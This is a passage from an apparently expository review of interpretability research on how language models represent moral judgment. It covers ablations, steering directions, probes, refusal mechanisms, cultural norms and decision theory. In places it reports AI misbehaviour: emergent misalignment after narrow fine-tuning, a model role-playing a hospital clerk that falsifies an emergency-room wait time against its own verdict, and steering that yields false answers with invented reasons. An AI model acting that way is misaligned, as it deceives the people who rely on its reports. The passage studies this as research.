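When the prompt included "morally", the ratio of the ten heads' share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms averaged 1.00 across the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio averaged 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for morality. Before running any model on the new pairs, the team had decided to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful specialisation. Comparing morality with each of the other four standards separately gave ratios between 0.91 and 1.09.

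The heads also don't seem to respond merely to the word "morally", because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten heads chosen at random.

Raw effects would have been misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. With "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads' raw effects on moral pairs were about three quarters of their effects on pairs about other norms. The same was true of the model's heads as a whole, so the difference is not evidence that these ten specialise in manners and prudence.

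The averages are more reliable than the results for single models. Ratios for individual models ranged from 0.70 to 1.22 over the two kinds of prompt, and many of their confidence intervals extended beyond the chosen range. The ratio also leaned slightly towards morality, at 1.12, when the team dropped the example sentences and kept "is morally". Replacing "morally" with "socially" gave 1.08, so most of that lean doesn't depend on a moral word.

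The search that picked the ten heads could have missed others that specialise in morality, so the team chose new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04. Heads chosen in the same way on pairs about other norms favoured those pairs by a factor of 1.01. Even a search aimed directly at heads with a larger share for morality found no more specialisation than similar searches found between two groups of non-moral norms.

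### Winning a raffle

The mechanism extends beyond norms. The ten heads' share was about a fifth larger on pairs about non-moral norms than on descriptive pairs, so the mechanism at first seemed to favour judgments of conduct. But the descriptive pairs were all about things, such as strawberries and harvests, while the others involved people. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person through no fault or merit of their own, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair.

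Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on the pairs about non-moral norms (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.09). With "morally", their share was about halfway between their shares on the non-moral norm pairs and on the pairs about things. So at least half of the apparent preference for norms was a preference for phrases about people. These extra pairs were checked by language models instead of the five human raters, but the models had first matched the raters well on the original pairs.

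"Normative" is too narrow a name for attention heads that respond to someone losing a raffle much as they respond to a breach of etiquette, because the person who loses a raffle has broken no norm. The heads seem to help the model judge whether something is good or bad, especially when it is good or bad for a person or done by one. This is close to valence, as described in the first section.

### What happens without the heads

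To test whether the models need the ten heads, the team replaced each head's output with its average over all prompts, which removed information about the particular phrase. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference that disappeared, as a median over the 14 models. Because some of these prompts rarely lead to an evaluative word, the figures use the odds of approving against disapproving words, not the difference in their probabilities. In the last two rows, the model answers "A" or "B".

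| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms | Descriptive pairs | Random heads, moral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then phrase and "is morally" | 28% | 34% | 28% | 2% |
| Examples, then phrase and "is" | 26% | 30% | 23% | 2% |
| Phrase and "is socially" | 37% | 35% | 22% | 4% |
| Phrase and "is" | 24% | 22% | 14% | 3% |
| Question: is this good or bad? | 30% | 35% | 30% | 3% |
| Choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% | 13% | 5% |
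| Which version contains a given word? | 7% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

In every row, the losses are similar for morality and for other norms. They are also much larger than the losses from removing random heads, except in the last row, where the model only has to find a word and doesn't evaluate anything.

The results are less consistent for the choice between two versions. The median loss is still large, but for moral pairs the ten heads mattered more than any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models, compared with 13 when the phrase was followed only by "is". In two of the instruction-tuned models, removing the heads strengthened the preference. The heads may therefore partly help turn an evaluation into words such as "good" and "wrong", rather than form it. If so, the sharing would partly reflect a common vocabulary, since people use "good" and "bad" for thefts, manners and weather.

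The heads also matter for text that Liga and colleagues did not write. They took 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half labeled acceptable (training an enormous dog to shake hands) and half unacceptable (smothering a crying baby). Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two groups by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. Even so, in the prompt with "morally", a randomly chosen acceptable scenario still scored higher than an unacceptable one about 86% of the time, down from about 90%. The test shows that the heads matter for moral judgment, but because all the scenarios are moral, it can't show whether the heads also matter for other norms.

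### Neurons and a shared direction

Two judgments can use the same attention heads without sharing a representation, because one head can write different information along different directions. The team therefore also examined neurons and hidden states.

They measured how each neuron's activity changed between the acceptable and the unacceptable version of a pair. In the late layers of every model, the changes on moral pairs correlated with those on pairs about other norms at 0.70 to 0.94. The correlation between moral and descriptive pairs was lower, at 0.45 to 0.88. The ablation results varied more. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling the neurons that changed most consistently weakened both moral and non-moral judgments in ten of the 14 models. Without the word, disabling them strengthened both kinds of judgment in several of the larger models, which is hard to explain if these neurons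 only encode the verdict.

The evidence from directions in the models' activations is clearer. The team found a direction by subtracting the activations for unacceptable versions from those for acceptable ones. When they added it three quarters of the way through the network, all 14 models evaluated moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases more favourably. The increase was 40 to 240% of the usual gap between the two versions of a pair.

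They also calculated the direction separately for moral pairs and for pairs about other norms, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.72 to 0.94. Ablating the moral direction would therefore remove 52 to 88% of the squared length of the direction for other norms, by the arithmetic in the first section. An engineer could hardly weaken a model's disapproval of cruelty this way without also weakening its disapproval of bad manners and careless reasoning.

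The much lower average cosine of 0.26 in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* doesn't contradict this, because the paper compares directions for subjects such as care and loyalty rather than directions from unacceptable to acceptable. Liga and colleagues consider their results compatible with that study and with *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*.

### What remains specific to morality

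The models can distinguish moral matters from other kinds. Given five examples and a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. A classifier could also identify the standard from the output the ten evaluative heads added to the hidden state, with a median accuracy of 83%. It did just as well with ten random heads, so this information is widely available in the network and not specific to the evaluative heads.

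To test whether the information influences the verdict, the team used a *Jacobian lens*, a method that estimates from an intermediate hidden state which words the model is tending to produce. The lens provides a direction for words such as "morality" and "ethics". In seven of the eight models tested, all with at most 3 billion parameters, removing this direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard lowered the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%. Preferences on other pairs fell less or not at all. The effect was specific to morality in all seven of those models when the prompt lacked the word "morally", but in only one model when the prompt included it.

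In four Llama models, disabling a few hundred neurons chosen for responding differently to moral pairs lowered moral preferences by 5 to 9% and left other preferences almost unchanged. But moral pairs also differ from other pairs in subject matter, so the team wrote "twins" that keep the situation the same, such as a driver who fails to fasten a child's seatbelt and a driver who fails to fasten their own. Disabling the neurons weakened both judgments about equally, with a difference of one or two percentage points in two of the models. The neurons had mostly responded to the kind of situation described rather than to whether somebody else would suffer. The SAE features that first looked moral mostly responded to the word "morally".

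The models' answers sometimes differed between the twins. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference for the safer act was stronger when other people were at risk, and it was weaker in none. Something in the networks therefore gives extra weight to harm to others, but the components identified so far account for very little of that extra weight.

The most natural reading is that a model reaches its verdict mainly through machinery shared across different kinds of norms, and adjusts that verdict according to the kind of case it recognises. Recognising that a case is moral does not by itself provide a verdict on it.

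### The debate in psychology

These findings seem to favor Haidt, Sripada and Stich over Turiel, but Liga and colleagues take no side in that dispute. They studied parts of language models, and models could reach moral verdicts quite differently from people.

Their test also leaves out part of Turiel's distinction, because none of the 227 pairs varies whether an authority permits the act. A model could use the same heads to judge hitting and talking out of turn, yet change its verdict only for talking out of turn when the teacher permits it. The shared heads would then form the verdict, and the distinction between morality and convention would depend on the input they receive.

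### Evidence from training

If a model represents different kinds of evaluation in the same way, training that changes one should change the others. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other areas of aesthetics. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of examples. The trained model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions an average of 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and equally forcefully, had notably less effect. None of the training examples was harmful, so the result suggests a link between taste and morality. It also fits the study by Cho and colleagues, in which models' ratings conflated moral, grammatical and economic value.

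Misalignment may spread for reasons other than a shared evaluative mechanism. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that trained models gave more evil answers to test questions that were closer to the training examples in the original model's hidden states (the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73). They found no general direction for misalignment that transferred between models trained in this way. Their results suggest that the spread depends on how closely a question resembles the training data, whereas a common scale of good and bad would predict a broader spread. But a direction can serve several kinds of judgment within each model even if it doesn't transfer between models, so their result doesn't refute the shared mechanism.

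### How far the result reaches

The 14 models come from three families, and the pattern is the same before and after instruction tuning, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training recipe. But the models have only 1 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. A larger model could develop more specialised mechanisms, so applying the result to much larger systems is a guess.

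The task is also narrow. Liga and colleagues read nearly all the verdicts from the probabilities of single words after short English phrases. They gave even the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete rather than a conversation. A chatbot that reasons for several paragraphs about a dilemma may draw on other components. Removing the ten heads also leaves about three quarters of the preference intact, which means that much of the process lies outside the part the team examined most closely.

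The study's most important limit is that every pair requires an evaluation, even the descriptive pairs, which are about whether a harvest or a building is good. None of the pairs tests factual recall, such as naming the capital of France. The study therefore shows that moral judgment is entangled with other evaluation, but provides almost no evidence about whether it is entangled with factual knowledge. The closest test is in the last row of the table, where removing the heads barely affected the models' ability to identify which version contained a given word, but finding a word in the prompt requires no knowledge of the world.

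### Calling something good and calling it true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, did make a comparison with facts. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's decision at 0.89. Steering the model along the same direction also changed how positively it judged news headlines, and shifted its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana".

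The model's positions on this axis then correlated almost perfectly with its positions on an axis that Lu and colleagues derived from simple facts about the alphabet. The correlation was 0.995 when the model judged whether one letter comes before another. Because it compares positions rather than the directions of the axes, as a cosine would, it doesn't show how much of one direction would remain if the other were removed. The model also had to answer "right" or "wrong", which are evaluative words.

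The steering results are harder to dismiss. The axis came only from statements about values, but pushing the model along it produced false answers to factual questions, with invented reasons for them. For example, the model's justification for placing "ice" before "house" in the dictionary was that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight instruction-tuned models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

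Lu and colleagues think the axis carries a signal for *assent*, which determines whether the model endorses a claim, and does not store the facts themselves. This is a more limited interpretation than the result could support, since it could also mean that values and factual knowledge are entangled. In the smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the truth, as a signal for assent should. Under steering, the models also sometimes gave correct reasons and then an answer that contradicted them, so the knowledge was still available in those cases. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence on a plain calculation such as 3 + 8, which involves no claim to accept or reject, but they did not test this.

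This interpretation may also explain why steering along moral directions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* lowered MMLU scores so little. Moral wrongs and breaches of convention both deserve disapproval, so subtracting one from the other would have removed much of any shared signal for approval or assent. On MMLU, the model also picks one of four answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single claim. Steering along the shared axis would be much more likely to lower scores on a true-or-false test, even if the model retained every fact it had learned.

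## The view that moral understanding is ordinary knowledge and only the decision is separate

A third view of morality in language models holds that a model learns what betrayal is and how people regard it in the same way that it learns geography, by predicting text, and that later training adds a small mechanism that turns some of this understanding into a decision, such as whether to refuse a request. The understanding would then be hard to separate from the rest of the model's knowledge, but the decision would be easy to isolate and change. Lu and colleagues found a similar division when they pushed a model into false answers. It sometimes still gave the correct reasons, so it had kept the knowledge.

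If this view is right, moral content should appear during pretraining and survive instruction tuning largely intact. The decision should first appear during instruction tuning and depend on only part of what the model knows. Much of the evidence comes from a series of studies by Orion Reblitz-Richardson. The studies mainly use the OLMo models because their developer, Ai2, publishes checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

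### How early moral content appears

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining. Each probe learned to tell apart two versions of a sentence that differ by a word or two. The table gives the first checkpoint at which a probe's accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%. The last column shows how well a classifier does if it sees only which words a sentence contains.

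| What the probe distinguishes | Example | First reaches 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | From words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | "She betrayed the woman" or "She greeted the woman" | Step 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | Excellent or terrible food | Step 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning built from several words | Lying to protect or to humiliate a younger brother | Step 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
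| Syntax | "Handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | Step 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The table's rows are in the same order as the values in its last column, so a probe may simply succeed sooner when the words alone make the answer easier to predict, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The order therefore doesn't establish that the model learns right and wrong before grammar. The figure of 5,000 steps is also uncertain, because it comes from the average of four runs, and in two of them the moral probe reached 70% only at step 7,000, later than the syntax probe.

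A transfer test provides better evidence. The sentences whose moral meaning depends on several words fall into four kinds, depending on whether the moral difference comes from the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the kinds, using the final pretrained model, and tested them on the fourth. The probes were right 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that saw only the words. The four kinds share almost no distinguishing words, so the probes must have detected something more general. In the early checkpoints, accuracy on the same test reached about 82% by step 9,000, when the model had processed less than 1% of its eventual training text.

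The probes may have detected favourable wording rather than anything moral. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all favourable words, but a classifier that only counts words cannot capture that similarity. A fairer comparison would use a classifier that takes into account the meanings of single words. Some of the pairs are hard to explain this way, though. For example, giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, even though "wealthy" is the more pleasant word.

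Explicit moral teaching seems to add little. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint from step 1,000 and trained three copies of it further: one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on the writings of Charles Darwin. The probe for moral words ended at 74 or 75% accuracy in all three. The copy trained on moral statements differed only in that random noise in its hidden states disrupted the probe more easily. The training runs were short and the model was small, but the results fit the idea that models learn moral content from ordinary prose.

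However, a model may store two things in different places even if it learns them from the same text. It learns both French and arithmetic during pretraining, for example, and the work of Han and colleagues suggests that a network can develop fairly distinct mechanisms for different kinds of problem. None of the four probes concerns facts about the world, so they show when moral content becomes readable but not whether it shares weights with the model's factual knowledge.

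### What later training changes

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked moral content in a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, through 25 stages of pretraining and later training. The moral directions came from contrasting each of three collections of texts (everyday stories, fables and the ETHICS benchmark) with neutral sentences. After 1,000 steps, the moral directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their final pretrained form. The similarity later rose to 0.999, but this figure is less informative because the models being compared were by then nearly identical.

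Instruction tuning began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This stage lowered the cosine to 0.757, a turn of about 40 degrees. The later stages, which reward the model for better answers, hardly changed it. At every stage, a probe distinguished moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy.

Reblitz-Richardson describes this as a single rotation that leaves moral comprehension intact. That is plausible, but 40 degrees is a substantial turn, since two directions that far apart share only 57% of their squared length (see the arithmetic in the first section). If fine-tuning turned non-moral directions just as far, moral content would have kept its position relative to other content. If it turned the moral directions much further, it changed how the model represents morality in particular. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*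 reports similar timing in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A shared subspace for moral endorsement exists in the base models, and supervised fine-tuning reshapes it more than later preference training does.

Refusal, by contrast, has only a weak precursor in pretraining, and most of it develops later. The base model already has a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine similarity with the finished model's refusal direction is only 0.155. That is about twice what Reblitz-Richardson took as the upper limit of chance.

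### How much moral content affects refusal

To see what a refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson patched activity between 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling an employer's funds, and the other for help managing those funds honestly. Copying activity from one request into the other shifts two readings taken just before the model replies, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. The experiment then copied only the part of the activity that lies along a limited number of moral directions:

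transfer = shift when copying only the moral part ÷ shift when copying everything

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer for moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Transfer for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

As the number of directions grows, more of the effect on moral judgment transfers, but the effect on refusal levels off at three directions. About three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside all 16 moral directions. A single direction for harmfulness gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, more than the 16 moral directions combined. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on perceived harm and doesn't use most of the model's moral understanding. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the results support, since the harm direction leaves two thirds of the effect unexplained.

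The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal transfer at 16 directions runs from 0.13 to 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap between the two rows of the table. For a related measure of the difference between judgment and refusal, the estimate is 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The levelling off appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later, so it is probably not due to chance. But the readings are positions along internal directions, not replies. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one of the study's tests, which makes it an unusual model for studying refusal.

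The results for other models are mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal also seems to depend mainly on harm, but the only evidence is a correlation between directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal transfer was 0.54 across 19 pairs, which are too few to tell whether it differs from the transfer for judgment.

Llama-3.1-8B is a clear exception. At an earlier layer, chosen for comparison with OLMo-3, its refusal transfer was 0.85 and its judgment transfer 0.79, so refusal drew on moral content about as broadly as judgment did. Some models, including OLMo-3, keep their moral judgment when refusal is weakened, but in Llama the accuracy of moral judgments fell from 75% to 60%. Random interventions of the same kind left Llama's accuracy at about 75%.

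The intervention revealed that refusal and moral judgment are entangled in Llama, but the angle between their directions did not. The cosine of that angle is 0.08 in Llama and 0.10 in OLMo-3, so by this measure the two look equally separate in both models.

### Refusal is not a moral judgment

Even if refusal were separate from moral understanding in every model, this would not show that a model's values are separate from its knowledge, because refusing a request is not the same as judging it wrong. Developers train models to refuse for many reasons, including legal risk and bad publicity. Similarly, a cashier can follow a shop's rule against selling alcohol without proof of age while having no opinion about drinking, and we wouldn't learn much about the cashier's morals by studying how they check IDs.

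The objection defeats any argument that relies on refusal alone. But the view also has a broader form, in which later training determines how a model uses its moral understanding in general. Testing this form requires comparing a model's moral judgments with what it does when there is no request to refuse.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares what a model judges right with what it chooses. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency room wait is 38 minutes, and the hospital earns a bonus only if the figure is below 30. The bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model plays Dana and chooses from a short list of options, which include entering 38 minutes and entering 29. In a separate conversation, it says which option Dana should choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged the honest entry right, but when it played Dana,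 it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

In 19% of the scenarios that at least sometimes tempted this model, it acted against its own verdict more often than not, compared with 10% of matched versions without the incentive. This difference is borderline because its confidence interval starts at zero. A finer measure, based on the probability of each option, gives clearer evidence that the incentive widened the gap between acting and judging, by about 5 percentage points (2 to 9).

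The most useful comparison is between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3, which started from the same pretrained weights. Across 586 scenarios, the incentive widened the gap by 2.8 points in Meta's model and by 0.1 points (−0.7 to 1.0) in Tulu 3. The difference must therefore come from what their developers did after pretraining. This supports the claim that later training affects whether a model acts on its verdicts, although the effect is small and the study did not look for the mechanism inside the network.

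The study provides no evidence that OLMo-3's conduct depends on harm in the way its refusals seem to. If it did, the model should have acted against its own verdicts least often when the tempting option would hurt somebody. It didn't, but the samples were too small to detect a difference of less than about 40 percentage points.

### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

So far the separate decision has been about what to do. A bolder version of the view says that later training produces the moral verdict itself, and that a base model has what it needs to reach a verdict but doesn't use it. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer the most direct evidence for this in *Decoded but Unused*. They took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote each in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. They then asked the base and instruction-tuned versions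 of Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified, and measured how strongly each model favoured "Yes" over "No".

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version | 0.04 (−0.09 to 0.16) | 12.18 (9.48 to 14.82) |
| Alignment of framing with the answer at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

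The shift is in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by nearly 200,000. The last row is the cosine between the framing direction, which separates sympathetic from condemning versions, and the answer direction, which raises "Yes" relative to "No" in the output. Before rounding, the cosine is 8.4 times larger in the instruction-tuned model, but this ratio overstates the difference because the base model's cosine is close to zero. Even in the tuned model, the answer direction accounts for only about 9% of the framing direction's squared length.

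Other tests suggest that this modest overlap matters. Ten attention heads, most of them just before layer 25, accounted for 59% of the shift, while ten random heads accounted for none of it. The framing direction also aligned somewhat with the contrast between "True" and "False" and between "correct" and "incorrect", but barely with the contrast between "cat" and "dog". This pattern resembles the assent signal that Lu and colleagues described. General pleasantness doesn't explain the result, because cheerful and gloomy descriptions of food or weather produced almost no alignment at the same layer.

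The sympathetic and condemning versions, however, differ in the facts they mention as well as in tone. In one dilemma, a man destroys most of the world to save his own people. He narrates the sympathetic version, and a refugee boy he kills narrates the condemning one. A careful human reader might also judge the man more harshly after hearing from the boy. The probe therefore shows that the base model represents how a story is told, but not that it represents whether the act was right.

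Another, simpler explanation for the base model's indifference is that it has had no training in answering questions, so its "Yes" and "No" may not express a verdict. The base models that Liga and colleagues studied did favour better acts over worse ones when the prompt was an unfinished sentence, usually with two examples before it. In the same study, instruction tuning changed the overall size of the attention heads' effects on moral pairs, which fell by almost half in two small models, but hardly changed how those effects were divided among the heads. Base models therefore seem to have the mechanisms for moral evaluation already, and instruction tuning may mainly teach them to use those mechanisms when asked a direct question.

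Konrad and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from three families and found a shift in all of them. But they compared only one of those models with its base version, so the claim that framing affects the verdict only after instruction tuning relies on one pair.

### Knowing a norm and giving a verdict

If pretraining provides moral understanding, that understanding may be only norm knowledge. A model trained on enough novels and court reports would learn that people condemn betrayal, and every probe in this section could succeed on that knowledge alone. The bolder version of the view would then be almost true by definition, since a base model would have knowledge of what people think but no verdicts of its own.

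A model's answers about what is right can differ from its predictions of what people will do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, such as a burglary, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. The models rated reporting as right in more than 90% of cases on average, and answered that they would report the crime themselves about as often. But they predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the criminal was close to the witness.

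These models clearly distinguish what is right from what people do. But people don't always do what they approve of. Most of us would agree that a burglar's brother ought to call the police, but wouldn't be surprised if he didn't. The models' verdicts may perfectly match their knowledge of what society approves of, so this study doesn't separate the two.

Cultural differences offer a better test, because a custom expected in one society may look wrong by another's standards. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, studied six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They trained a classifier to find a boundary in each model's hidden states between acceptable and unacceptable acts, using ETHICS scenarios labeled by people in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. They then gave the models 1,818 scenarios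 about customs in 75 countries and asked whether each person's conduct was socially acceptable. In one scenario, a guest in Lebanon presents flowers to her host with both hands, which is good manners there.

The boundary predicted the models' mistakes. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B tended to reject an acceptable custom more strongly the further the custom lay towards the unethical side (correlation −0.55), and it was more likely to approve of unacceptable conduct that lay towards the ethical side (0.59). Instruction tuning strengthened the pattern in several models, including LLaMA-3.1 8B, where the correlation for acceptable customs went from −0.40 to −0.64, but it made almost no difference in LLaMA-2 7B. The correlation was weak or absent in three of the four Gemma models.

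Ramezani and Xu also steered models towards the ethical side of the boundary. In LLaMA-2 7B, this raised a combined measure of accuracy by 20%, which they take as evidence that the boundary affects the answers. But in LLaMA-2 13B, for which they report more detail, steering made the model approve more of both acceptable and unacceptable customs, which a general push towards saying yes would also do.

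A model's own moral verdicts may distort its knowledge of other cultures' norms. If so, the two are entangled, and more so after instruction tuning. But the boundary comes from the judgments of people in three English-speaking countries, so it may itself represent knowledge of what those people approve of. The mistakes would then show the model applying one culture's norms to another, without any verdict of its own. The scenarios also only imply the culture, so a model that fell back on familiar manners may not have known which country's customs applied.

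Ramezani and Xu addressed this last problem with 1,227 multiple-choice questions about particular cultures. In eight of the 12 models, the wrong answers the model chose were closer to the ethical side than the correct answers it missed. Naming the culture therefore doesn't remove the effect, but this result doesn't show whose ethics the boundary represents.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the explanation based on default norms. In *The Culture Within*, they tested three models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points, so the models knew many of the other countries' norms but did not apply them by default.

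The same study shows that a model can retain its knowledge of a norm while answering against it. Arif and colleagues added false statements to the prompts, such as a claim that Indonesians open gifts at once, when in fact they usually set them aside to open later. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the share of answers consistent with the real norm from 58% to 18%. When the team blocked the model's attention to the false statement while it answered, the share returned to 58%. Blocking attention in just four of the 32 layers achieved nearly three quarters of that recovery.

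A full block has much the same effect as deleting the sentence, so complete recovery is expected. The partial block is more informative because it suggests that the false claim determines the answer at a particular depth and leaves the model's knowledge of Indonesia in place. The third view predicts this pattern of intact knowledge and a separate route to the answer. But a claim in the prompt overrode the knowledge, and opening a gift early is hardly a moral matter. To separate verdicts from norm knowledge, an experiment would need cases like the duel, in which the model correctly answers that a society approved of an act and also answers that the act was wrong. It would also need an intervention that changes one of those answers without changing the other.

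## The view that no unique line divides beliefs from values

Defenders of the first three views disagree about where a model's moral judgment lies, but they all assume there is a line between judging and knowing. A fourth view is that there may be no single correct place to draw that line. The support for this view comes from decision theory and moral philosophy, and most of it predates language models.

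Even in ordinary choices, a change in belief can have the same effect as a change in values. The essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who used to fund a malaria charity and now fund research on making advanced AI safe. Both once thought that the research had a 0.001% chance of success and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, so its expected benefit was 100,000 lives, less than the charity could save with the same money. April now puts the chance at 10%. Autumn still puts it at 0.001%, but moral arguments about the distant future have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now expect the research to do as much good as saving a billion lives, so they make the same donations, even though April changed a belief and Autumn changed a value.

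We could probably tell them apart by their other choices, since Autumn should now also favour other projects that protect future generations. But a result in decision theory shows that two agents can have different beliefs and values but identical preferences.

### Trading probability for value

The result belongs to a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker formalized. Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) derives both probabilities and values from an agent's preferences among propositions, such as "the test result is good". The value of a proposition is how good things would be on average if it were true.

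In this theory, nothing has a value independent of beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a swim with friends. How much you value the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely you would then be to drown.

Let P be the probability of a proposition and V its value, and set the value of the certain event, which is true whatever happens, to zero. Broome shows that the agent's preferences stay the same if we replace P and V with

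P′ = P(1 + cV)

V′ = aV / (1 + cV)

Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps 1 + cV positive for every proposition.

To see why this works, let Q be the product of P and V. When two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true has a P equal to the sum of their P's and a Q equal to the sum of their Q's. The transformation replaces P with P + cQ and Q with aQ, which add up in the same way, so the new numbers still behave as probabilities and average values. The new value also rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking of propositions stays the same.

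Suppose a patient is waiting for a test result that is equally likely to be good (value 1) or bad (value −1). The clinic phones after every bad result and after half of the good ones. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the numbers change as follows.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| The certain event | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The clinic phones | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
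| The result is bad | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both columns of values give the same ranking. The new numbers describe a patient who is more optimistic about the result but dreads bad news more. Other choices of c would give other patients with the same preferences, who could assign a good result any probability between 0 and 1.

The same moral judgment can also come from different combinations of beliefs and values. A model that advises a doctor not to lie to a patient may assign a high probability to the patient finding out, or it may assign a low probability to discovery but give great weight to the betrayal of trust.

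New evidence might seem to separate beliefs from values. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives the example of an entrepreneur who has a 10% chance of making $9 billion but finds it more comforting to imagine a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is the same. Evidence that is twice as likely if the company will succeed than if it will fail raises the true probability from 10% to 18% and the comforting one from 90% to 95%. To match the new true expected profit, the comforting probability would have to be 164%, which is impossible.

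This defeats the entrepreneur's crude swap but not the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. That transformation only has to preserve the ranking, and it also adjusts every combination of an event with a piece of evidence. If the clinic phones, the first patient's probability of a good result falls from 50% to 33% and the second's from 75% to 60%, but the two patients still rank everything alike.

### When the split is unique

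The transformation has two limits that matter for language models. It never reverses a preference, so it can't turn a model that prefers honesty to fraud into one that prefers fraud. It also changes the probabilities only of propositions the agent would be glad or sorry to learn, because P′ equals P when V is zero. The result therefore gives no reason to doubt that a model's belief about the boiling point of water is separate from its values.

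Broome also says the split is unique if values are unbounded in both directions, meaning that for any number, however large, some proposition has a value above it and another has a value below its negative. Any c other than zero would then make 1 + cV negative for some proposition. Having no limit in only one direction isn't enough. Preferences like this are hard to picture in a person, and Broome finds Jeffrey's own account of them "intuitively opaque".

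Other decision theories reach a unique split by requiring more preferences. In Leonard Savage's theory, an agent must rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, even a gamble that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Such gambles could distinguish the two patients. The first would be indifferent between winning a prize if the result is good and winning it if a coin lands heads, while the second would bet on the result. But this only works if the prize is worth as much to them after bad news as after good news, which is an assumption about their values.

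### The preferences of an imperfect agent

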